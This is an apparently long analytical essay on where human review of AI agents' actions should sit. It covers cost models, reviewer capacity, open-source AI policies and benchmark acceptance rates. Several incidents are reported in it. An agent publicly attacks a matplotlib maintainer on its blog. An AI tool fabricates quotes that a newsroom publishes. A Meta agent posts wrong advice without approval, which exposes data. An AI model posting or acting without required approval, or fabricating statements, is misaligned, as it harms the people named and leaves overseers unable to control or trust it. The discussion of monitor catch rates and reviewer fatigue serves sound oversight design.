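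Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub to keep its account online as a public record. Deleting the account could have hidden the evidence people needed to judge his side of the story.

News coverage then added a second set of false statements. On February 13 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It removed the article two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) explains that an AI tool made up the quotations and that publishing them violated the site's policy. This time the AI's text passed through a professional newsroom before publication, and the fabricated quotations were still published.

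Shambaugh worried that readers would take the retraction to mean that the incident hadn't happened as described, and he reports that some did. He asked the site to restore the full text and explain specifically what was wrong. A labelled correction would have identified the false statements, which readers of the empty page had to guess.

### An answer on Meta's internal forum

Internal posts can also do damage. In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. A colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours employees could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view.

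Two people could have stopped the incident at Meta. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the agent's answer was meant only for the engineer who used it, so that engineer should have been the first to stop it. The public accounts don't establish whether the harness had an approval gate that failed or whether the engineer merely expected to be asked. The repair depends on which is true. A company can fix a faulty gate, but if the engineer only expected to be asked, the harness had nothing to enforce.

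The colleague who read the answer also had a chance to reject it before acting. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton emphasized this point, telling The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer identified it as a bot, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had checked further.

That describes the last step fairly but plays down the effect of posting in a shared forum. An answer shown to one engineer can mislead only that engineer, who knows where it came from and may test it first. Once it is on the forum, anyone with the same problem can act on it. Readers apparently didn't check the answer enough, despite the bot label. Amazon's account of its March incident with the outdated wiki describes a similar chain of events.

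Approval before posting might not have been enough. The engineer was using the agent to analyse the question, so they may not have known the right answer and could have passed on the same mistake. The Verge notes that a person might have tested the advice or thought it over before sharing it. Requiring approval would have given the engineer a chance to do this, but would not have ensured that they did.

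Meta closed the unauthorised access in under two hours. Deleting the forum post alone wouldn't have done this, because the exposure came from what the colleague did after reading it. Closing the access also couldn't undo the exposure of any data that employees had already seen. Meta says that nobody mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access. If that is right, the irreversible part of the exposure was small, but this depended on how employees behaved while the access was open.

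### Rules for agents that submit and post

Several open-source projects now have rules about who must check an agent's work before it is submitted. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a numerical computing library, forbids agents from writing and submitting code autonomously, so a person has to check the code and open the pull request. Silx, another scientific project, adopts NumPy's rules in its *Policy on generative AI*. It also bars AI from tasks marked as easy, because their value lies in what a person learns by doing them, which was also one of Shambaugh's reasons.

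webpack's *AI Usage Policy* lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read all AI-generated code or text before asking anyone else to review it. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, asks contributors to disclose their use of AI in advance. It chose not to ban agents because they can produce good code.

The strictest of these policies comes from The Carpentries, which teaches coding and data skills to researchers. Its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bans all contributions by agents, on the grounds that they act and publish comments without human review. Ordinary automated jobs are exempt.

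Some projects go further than a veto and require a person to write comments as well as review them. NumPy tells contributors not to use AI to speak for them in discussions, except for translation or grammar, and Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* tells them not to post AI output as comments. A person who reads an agent's reply, agrees with all of it and posts it has still broken the rule, even though they reviewed the reply properly.

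At least one software project has adopted a rule in direct response to the attack on Shambaugh. The Amsterdam project, which is very small, changed its code of conduct in an update titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*. Every contribution must now come from an identifiable person who accepts full responsibility for it.

Maintainers can't easily enforce any of this, because they usually can't tell whether the owner of the account that submitted the code has read it. Having a named person responsible helps after something goes wrong, and Shambaugh had no such name while the operator stayed hidden. But naming someone doesn't ensure that they reviewed the code beforehand.

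The rules also apply only in the projects' own spaces. Matplotlib already required human involvement, and Shambaugh enforced the requirement, but the agent attacked him on its own blog. For blogs and email, whoever runs the agent usually has to require review before publication, as happened at Garner Health.

### The case against reviewing everything

Prior review delays good posts along with bad ones. When Tran and colleagues wrote, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit from someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. While the correction of a factual error waited for review, readers would still see the error.

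Delaying a reply can also protect whoever published first. If Shambaugh's reply had waited 13 days for approval while the agent's post stayed up, most of the discussion would have taken place without it. A company that found a dangerous fault in its product would also want to publish a warning within minutes.

The delay grows when agents write faster than people can review. Suppose a company's reviewers can check 50 posts a day and its agents write 60. After 30 days, 300 posts are waiting, and a new one will take six days to reach the front of the queue. The company can hire more reviewers, have its agents write less, or let the reviewers skim, which is the same problem that fatigue causes in command approvals. Staffing is also a problem when people write the material. In April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped allowing new editions to adopt FlaggedRevs, partly because it took so many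 people to set up and maintain.

A reviewer can also use the veto to suppress something true. In the billing job, the engineer who checks the email to customers might have written the faulty tax code. That engineer could leave the draft unopened and keep customers from learning that the company owes them money. If the company sent the email and then tried to retract it, customers would at least know there was something to ask about.

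It matters who reviews and whether anyone else can find out what they refused. Wikipedia keeps a public record of rejected edits, so other editors can challenge a bad decision, but FlaggedRevs doesn't notify the author of the outcome, which makes a challenge less likely. A company's unsent drafts are usually private. The person an agent writes about would be a poor reviewer, because a rule that let Shambaugh block the agent's post would also let any maintainer block fair criticism. Readers who see only approved posts may also overrate the agent, and the same problem arises when people select which AI-written papers to submit.

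A company could still review some posts in advance. FlaggedRevs let trusted editors publish immediately, and a company could similarly let an agent update an internal progress page by itself while holding posts that name a person or go to customers. It would also hold technical advice that colleagues might act on, since the Meta incident shows that internal posts can cause harm.

Prior review can be more permissive than a ban. Wikipedia blocks people from editing through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, although earlier research found that Tor users' edits had substantial value. Tran and colleagues suggest that holding these edits for review could let Tor users contribute again. A project that now bans agents, as The Carpentries does, could also accept their contributions for review if it had enough volunteers to read them.

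## How the place of the veto changes expected harm

A company that approves an agent's actions in advance has to review all of them, including the harmless ones. If it relies on undoing actions instead, it has to step in only when something goes wrong, but it bears the full loss from any harm that goes unnoticed or can't be reversed. Which arrangement is better for the company depends on how dangerous the work is, how attentive the reviewers are and how often reversal works.

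### A small cost model

The model below is an illustration. The two catch rates come from Anthropic's study of paid testers, and every other number is invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an action is harmful | 0.001 |
| H | Cost of the harm if it stands | $100,000 |
| q | Catch rate | 13.6% (testers) or 89% (auto mode) |
| c | Cost of reviewing one action | $0.556 (20 seconds at $100 an hour) |
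| r | Chance that someone notices the harm and reverses it | Varies |
| k | Cost of a reversal | $5,000 |

With no control at all, the average action costs pH, or $100. With prior approval, the company pays for the review and for whatever harm the reviewer lets through:

c + p(1 − q)H

If it relies on reversal, a harmful action leads either to a repair or to the full harm:

p[rk + (1 − r)H]

Setting the two costs equal, dividing by p and subtracting H from both sides gives c/p − qH = r(k − H). The break-even point is therefore

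r = (qH − c/p) / (H − k)

Reversal is cheaper when r is above this value, provided a repair costs less than the harm.

With the testers' catch rate, the break-even r is (13,600 − 556) / 95,000, or about 14%. A company whose staff approve by reflex would do better with an undo process, even one that worked only one time in seven. With auto mode's catch rate and the same review cost, the break-even r is about 93%, which would be hard for any undo process to reach.

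Keeping the review cost the same favours the better reviewer, because a person who caught 89% of dangerous commands would probably need more than 20 seconds to review each command. At ten minutes per action, a review would cost $16.67 and the break-even r would fall to about 76%.

When nobody can reverse an action, r is zero, and review is worth paying for even at the testers' level of attention. It would prevent $13.60 of expected harm per action at a cost of 56 cents. Irreversible emails from agents therefore still warrant review despite the low catch rate, though that rate is a reason to stop relying on approval where undoing works.

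The formula also covers other veto points if q is the share of *all* harmful actions that a veto there would stop. Suppose half of an agent's harmful actions leave no trace in its pull request. If a merge reviewer catches 60% of the visible ones, q is only 30%. It is also 30% for an engineer who would refuse 60% of bad emails but opens only half the notices before the objection window closes.

Moving the veto also changes the cost of review. Approving the billing agent's forty commands at 20 seconds each costs about $22, while one ten-minute review of its pull request costs about $17. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) likewise calculates oversight costs per case, based on how often a case is expected to reach a decision that needs a person.

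### Using both controls

A company can also require approval before actions run and then try to reverse any harmful ones that get through. The cost per action is then c + p(1 − q)[rk + (1 − r)H]. The table assumes that reversal works half the time (r = 0.5).

| Control | Cost per action, q = 13.6% | Cost per action, q = 89% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Approval only | $86.96 | $11.56 |
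| Reversal only | $52.50 | $52.50 |
| Both | $45.92 | $6.33 |

The last row assumes that harmful actions a reviewer has missed are as easy to notice and reverse as any others. That is optimistic, because people can miss a subtle mistake both before and after it takes effect. If reversal worked for only 20% of the actions that got past the better reviewer, using both controls would cost $9.47 instead of $6.33.

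A single cause can also defeat both controls, as it did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. If an engineer uses the agent's own summary both to approve a change and to check it afterwards, one false summary defeats both checks. At PocketOS, one access token was enough to delete both the database and the backups the company could reach.

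Companies also can't choose the best setting for each control separately. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses a system in which a person and an automatic monitor watch partly correlated signals, and the automatic monitor alerts the person. Designers usually tune the automatic monitor for its own best performance, but the analysis finds that this doesn't make the pair perform best.

### False alarms and growing harm

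The model leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing good actions. If each wrongful refusal wastes $20 of work and a reviewer refuses 5.9% of good actions, as Yan's participants did, the company loses about $1.18 per action, twice the cost of the review.

Even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an automatic checker flags 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, roughly the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in two separate tests. In 100,000 actions with 100 harmful ones, it would correctly flag 89 and wrongly flag about 400. A person reviewing every flag would find that more than four in five were false alarms.

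The model also uses a fixed cost for reversal, although a wrong tax rate affects more bills every hour. Suppose a repair costs $5,000 at first and another $1,000 for each hour the problem goes unnoticed. Approval with an 89% catch rate is then cheaper than reversal if problems go unnoticed for more than about six and a half hours, even if the company eventually reverses every harmful action. With the testers' catch rate, the threshold is about 82 hours. A team that relies on reversal therefore benefits from finding mistakes faster as well as from better backups.

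Delay has the opposite effect, because it adds a cost to prior approval that the 56 cents doesn't include. How long an action waits depends largely on how many others are in the queue.

### How many agents one person can review

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each action can review 180 an hour. An agent that asks for approval every two minutes makes 30 requests an hour, so six such agents take up all of the reviewer's time.

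*Queue &amp; AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard queueing formula to this kind of bottleneck. Waiting time is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, so it rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. The waits below assume that requests arrive at random and that every review takes exactly 20 seconds.

| Agents | Reviewer time needed | Average wait for a review to start |
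|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 16 | 267% | Grows without limit |

In practice the queue would stop growing, because a paused agent sends no more questions. The agents would then spend much of their time idle.

Robotics researchers have a similar rule of thumb, which *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) attributes to Olson and Wood. They proposed that the number of robots one person can control is roughly the time each robot works alone divided by the time it needs from the person. In their simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. The agents here each work alone for 100 seconds and need 20 seconds of attention, so the rule gives five.

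Some projects already use many more agents than that. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that this took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in API costs, with no active human intervention. If each session had needed forty approvals, as in the billing job, a person would have spent about 444 hours on them. At $100 an hour, that would have cost more than twice as much as the agents did.

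When requests exceed capacity, reviewers have to skip some or rush them all. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewer time available. Sixteen agents would generate 480 requests an hour, so the reviewer could give 180 of them the full 20 seconds or all of them 7.5 seconds each.

Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that busy reviewers rationally check less, since time spent on one draft delays everything behind it. But the errors they miss come back later as rework and lengthen the same queue. Using AI therefore relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing and expected rework together take less time than doing the job by hand. For example, if a review takes 10 minutes and one draft in twenty later needs 4 hours of repairs, the average draft takes 22 minutes of human time. Using AI would then save time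 on a task that takes 30 minutes by hand but lose time on one that takes 20.

Reviewer fatigue also lowers q. If q falls from 17% to 5% over a long session, as the testers' figures suggest, the break-even r falls by about the same amount, so the case for approving every action weakens during the session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates selective review. When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of actions lowered that share to 42%. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve and on a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, so the 64% isn't a target for a real team.

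*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. This would give a company its own figure for q, so it wouldn't have to use Anthropic's.

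#### Which actions to send to a person

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In the cost model, if an action can't be reversed, a review is worth its cost when the expected harm pH exceeds c/q. This threshold is about $4.09 for the testers and $0.62 for a reviewer who catches 89%. A less attentive reviewer should therefore see fewer, more dangerous actions.

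*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If the harm from an unreviewed action starts at a third of the review cost, the best policy in the paper's example is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. Full autonomy is worse because errors compound. But in the model, review removes all the harm, which makes review look far more valuable than the testers' results suggest. The paper presents the model as conceptual, and the 78% depends on its assumption about how fast errors spread.

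### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose choosing between human and automatic review by which has the better expected value. Their method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, the benefit or harm from each correct or wrong decision, and the prior probability of a failure. The small model above leaves out false alarms and the benefits of correct decisions.

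A rough comparison that counts only costs shows why those inputs matter. With the catch rates from Anthropic's study, replacing a tester with auto mode would reduce expected harm by $75.40 per action. If each wrongful refusal costs $20, even refusing every good action would cost only about $20 per action, too little to offset that reduction.

If the harm were $1,000 instead of $100,000, the advantage would shrink to about 75 cents. Auto mode would then be worse overall if its false alarm rate were more than about 3.8 percentage points above the testers'. Anthropic didn't report a false alarm rate for the testers, so its study doesn't show which is better for low-stakes work.

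Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare different modes of automation. A company could therefore use it once to decide who should approve actions and again to decide who should check for damage afterwards. The answers may differ, because a classifier may be better at recognising a dangerous command in seconds, while a support worker who reads customers' complaints may be the first to notice billing errors.

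### Who gets the blame

A reviewer can have little effect on the outcome and still take the blame for it. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charging the driver. A preliminary federal report later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in Volvo safety features were switched off while Uber's software was driving. The driver had some control and may have been looking down, so the question is how much blame she deserved.

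Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. Blame fell on the machine and its manufacturer. Technicians couldn't have known about the fault unless patients reported pain, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

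Anthropic's tester study suggests how an agent's reviewer could end up in this position. If an employee had reviewed the 116 dangerous commands after auto mode allowed them, and had done no better than the testers, the log would record that employee's approval of 110 of them.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) tries to measure a person's real share of responsibility. In one case, the share is below 10% when the person and the automation use similar thresholds for acting, and rises to 40% or 50% when their thresholds differ greatly. A reviewer who would have made the same decision as the classifier therefore adds little, even if the company records their approval every time.

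Amazon's Kiro outage is less clear-cut. According to the Financial Times account in Fortune (2026), the December outage happened after engineers let Kiro make changes, and Amazon called it user error. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The engineer may have had real control over what Kiro was allowed to do, but if the permissions were broader than expected, whoever set up the role probably shares responsibility. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests it saw a weakness beyond one person's mistake.

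Misplaced blame can also increase expected harm. A company that can blame an accident on a careless reviewer has less reason to improve the approval screen or reduce the number of prompts. If reviewers expect to be punished for bad approvals but not for delays, they may refuse good actions to protect themselves. Reviewers judged mainly on speed will probably approve too much.

### Does a safety net encourage riskier work?

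A company with a better undo system might give its agents riskier tasks. In the model, reversal that works half the time cuts the expected cost of an action from $100 to $52.50. If the company then gives agents tasks with twice the potential harm, the expected cost rises to $102.50, slightly more than before it could undo anything. That could still be worthwhile if the new tasks are valuable enough, but the company would be wrong to expect lower losses.

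Research on air traffic control supports a related worry, that people monitor less closely when software is monitoring too. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which software warned controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths. The software was highly reliable and usually helped controllers report conflicts sooner. In one scenario, it missed a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's plan to change course. Controllers noticed the conflict late or not at all, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less than when they handled the same situation without the software.

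That experiment measured attention, not the tasks people chose to hand over. Anthropic reports an increase in pull requests among auto mode users, but this doesn't show whether they gave Claude more dangerous work. The effect also depends on what the safety net replaces. At the payroll company Gusto, permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards skipping the checks entirely, so auto mode may have reduced risk there even if it also encouraged longer tasks. A company could test the effect better by giving a randomly chosen half of its engineers a reliable rollback system and comparing the permissions and tasks that the two halves give their agents.

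## How the place of the veto changes measured capability

Moving the engineer's veto doesn't change what the billing agent can do, but it can change the success rate that the company measures. Suppose the agent gets one try at each of 100 billing faults, and 30 of its fixes are good enough to use. The company could measure this agent in three ways:

- An automatic score counts the fixes that pass a program's tests when the agent works alone. If the tests also let through 20 bad fixes, the score is 50%.
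- An acceptance rate counts the fixes that a person lets through after reading them. A perfect reviewer would accept 30%.
- Joint output counts the faults that the agent and the reviewer fix between them. If the reviewer can send a bad fix back for up to four more tries, and every try has the same 30% chance, they fix 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The 83% is optimistic because some faults are harder than others. If the agent can never fix 70% of them, more tries won't help and joint output stays at 30%.

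### Patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared automatic scores with acceptance rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. For each issue, an agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) and an automatic grader tests it.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

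The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

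METR counted any patch that failed the automatic grader as one the maintainers would refuse. To check this assumption, it had the maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. The grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues.

By METR's counts, the five models passed the automatic grader on 265 of 475 attempts, or about 56%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points lower, which puts it at about a fifth.

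Some refusals were about style or a project's conventions. Others were because the patch didn't fix the issue or broke other code, faults the tests had missed. A yes-or-no veto can also hide progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

#### Adjusting for refused human patches

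Maintainers refuse good human work too. METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged, and they accepted 68%.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%, so they accept its work half as often as those human patches. The automatic score needs no adjustment because METR assumes the human patches pass the grader 100% of the time. The adjustment narrows the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2 and raises the models' average acceptance rate to just under a third.

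With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. The 50% in the example could then be from 43% to 63%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

The human patches had already passed one review, while the agents had a single attempt and no chance to revise, so an adjusted rate of 50% doesn't mean that an agent is half as good as a human programmer. If a maintainer wanted a function renamed, the patch counted as refused, even if the agent could have renamed it in a minute.

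For this reason METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. But small complaints don't seem to explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models scored roughly half as high as they did under automatic grading.

The study's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so its results don't show how often maintainers would accept a current agent's patches. METR found some evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than automatic scores, by 9.6 points a year. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

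### A maintainer's criteria without the maintainer

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgment into an automatic grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria a pull request must meet before they would merge it. Tests and an AI grader apply these criteria, and no maintainer reads the agents' patches. The resulting score is meant to predict how often maintainers would merge them.

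Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would treat failing one as a reason to refuse the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score that also includes less important criteria such as readability.

One task asked for a new function to handle every warning a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would move. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed, though in an ordinary review one comment would probably have fixed it.

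Each task's author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grader, then writes a valid alternative to see whether the grader rejects it. Cognition reports an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. But Cognition sells a coding agent itself, and the claim is hard for outsiders to check because the company keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

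#### Version 2.0 and the best current score

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is harder than version 1.1. Its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Graders also put more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. In the billing job, an agent that corrected the tax on invoices but left the same fault in refunds could fail.

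The same models scored much lower on the new version:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |

SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. The company changed the tasks and the criteria together, so the table doesn't show how much of each drop came from a stricter veto and how much from harder tasks.

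*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the best score is now 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% in the same comparison, though Carbon ran at a medium reasoning setting and Fable at a very high one. More reasoning doesn't always help, since Fable scored worse at its maximum setting than at the one just below it. Fable cost $44.70 per task at the maximum, compared with $6.72 at a lower setting.

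OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, eight days after Fable. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Sol nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, but gives no score for either.

Fable's 49.1% is an average score across its patches. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero and one that passes scores at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of the patches must have passed, and probably more did. If 60% passed with an average score of 82%, for example, the overall score would be about 49%.

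The score also can't be compared with METR's adjusted figures, because Cognition doesn't divide it by a human baseline. Some merged human work might well fail this benchmark. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition often found subtle problems in the merged changes when it checked them.

A company's own approval rules don't affect any of these scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works autonomously in a container. An agent that scores 49.1% there might finish no tasks in a deployment where the harness waits for approvals and nobody is present to give them.

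### The least help an agent needs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an assisted evaluation, which measures the least help an agent needs to reach a set success rate, T, rather than only how often it succeeds alone. A user stands by, helps when the agent asks, and records what they did.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, the evaluator rates it L5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject what it proposes. If it now reaches T, it is L4.
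3. If it still falls short, the user gives advice as well, as at L3. The user becomes more involved with each round until the agent reaches T.

Rating an agent L1 this way would take five rounds. To save time, the evaluator can start at the level they expect the agent to reach, then test with less help if it passes and more if it fails.

#### An agent that fails alone

Suppose the company sets T at 80% and gives the billing agent 100 tasks. Working alone, the agent completes 62. In another 25 it writes a correct fix, but the harness can't deploy it without a signature. In the remaining 13 the fix is wrong. The agent scores 62% and fails.

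In the next round, a user signs every deployment the agent requests. The 25 correct fixes go live, the agent reaches 87%, and the evaluator rates it L4. The user gives permission but adds no knowledge, so if the company dropped the signature rule, the same model would reach 87% without the user.

A user can also pass on knowledge by approving or rejecting an agent's choices. Suppose a different agent has to guess which of four tax rules is right. Alone, it succeeds 25% of the time. If the user can reject a wrong choice and let it choose another, its success rate rises to 50% with one rejection, 75% with two and 100% with three. After three rejections, the user has in effect chosen the rule by answering only yes or no.

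Both agents could be rated L4, although only the one waiting for a signature was capable of doing the work. The difference would be visible in the user's log if it recorded rejections separately from approvals.

The rating also depends on T. The agent that completed 62 tasks alone would be L5 if the company had set T at 60%. If T were 90%, the agent would need more than approvals, because approving the 13 wrong fixes wouldn't correct them.

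Measured capability also depends on who is helping. The procedure works best if more help never makes the results worse, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a user who can't follow very complex information may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. A user as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers would add very little beyond approvals. An evaluator comparing two agents therefore needs to give them the same user, or at least users of similar skill.

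### Flawless work from an agent that usually fails

Now suppose that the company counts only the work its reviewer accepts. The agent writes 100 fixes, 30 of them good, and a perfect reviewer merges those 30 and rejects the rest. All of the agent's changes in the main code work, even though the agent succeeded only 30% of the time.

Real reviewers miss some bad work and refuse some good work. If g is the share of fixes that are good, a the share of good fixes the reviewer accepts and q the catch rate, the share of accepted fixes that are good is

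ga / [ga + (1 − g)(1 − q)]

The table applies this to the agent with 30 good fixes in 100, using catch rates from earlier sections. Those rates come from studies of agents' actions, not of code review, so they are only illustrative. The reviewer accepts every good fix except in the row for Yan's participants.

| Reviewer | Good fixes accepted | Bad fixes accepted | Share of accepted fixes that are good |
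|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 30 | 60.5 | 33% |
| Catches 59.6% and accepts 94.1% of good work, like Yan's participants | 28.2 | 28.3 | 50% |
| Catches 89%, like auto mode | 30 | 7.7 | 80% |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100% |

If 30% of an agent's fixes are good and a reviewer catches 89% of the bad ones, about 80% of the accepted fixes are good. A stronger agent whose fixes are 80% good would produce the same quality of accepted work with no reviewer. Someone who sees only the accepted work can't tell the two cases apart. If the company then removes the review because the results look good, quality stays at 80% with the stronger agent but falls to 30% with the weaker one.

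The weaker agent also takes up more of the reviewer's time. At ten minutes a review, the perfect reviewer spends about 33 minutes for each good fix from this agent, compared with 12.5 minutes for an agent that is right 80% of the time.

Merge rates on GitHub have the same weakness because they leave out discarded attempts. Benchmarks can have it too, if a laboratory runs a model repeatedly and reports its best attempt. Lu and colleagues avoided this in the original FrontierCode by running each model five times at every reasoning setting and averaging the results. However, they reported each model at its best setting, which is a milder form of selection.

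### The AI Scientist's three papers

In 2025, people made this kind of selection among AI-written research papers. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, comes up with a hypothesis, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it before publication, as agreed with the organisers.

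The team chose the three papers it thought best from those the system had written and submitted them unedited. The success rate of one in three therefore applies to papers that had already survived one human veto. If the system had written 20 papers, a number invented for this example, and only one was good enough, a perfect selector would have included it among the three, and the workshop would have seen one success in three from a system that succeeds one time in 20.

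A person who only chooses among finished papers can't add ideas to them, so the result shows that the system could produce a paper of that standard, but not how often. The frequency matters more to anyone who would have to read the system's other papers. Workshops also usually have lower acceptance standards than the main conference.

The same research programme later relied less on human selection. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature in 2026, also uses an automated reviewer to score the system's papers, and reports that the scores rise as the underlying models improve. The reviewer can grade every paper, including those people would have discarded. But automatic scores can differ from human judgement, as when METR's maintainers refused many patches that had passed an automatic grader. An automated reviewer that agrees with people about human papers could still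 misjudge AI-written ones, which may have different faults.

### The 88% at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

DeepMind's agents might be able to succeed alone more than 12% of the time, because once an engineer has corrected an agent's course, nobody can find out whether it would have succeeded without help. Engineers may also step in because it is quicker than waiting, or because they want the code written in a particular way. "Steering" could mean anything from naming the right file to redesigning the change.

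The 88% figure probably doesn't count approval as steering. If DeepMind requires a person to approve every merge, as many companies do, counting approvals would have made it 100%. In that case, the figure covers help given during the work, which puts the person in one of the roles below approver in Feng and colleagues' scheme.

The other 12% may be routine changes that people were happy to leave alone, such as updating a version number, rather than the most impressive successes. Some may also have contained mistakes that a person paying attention would have corrected.

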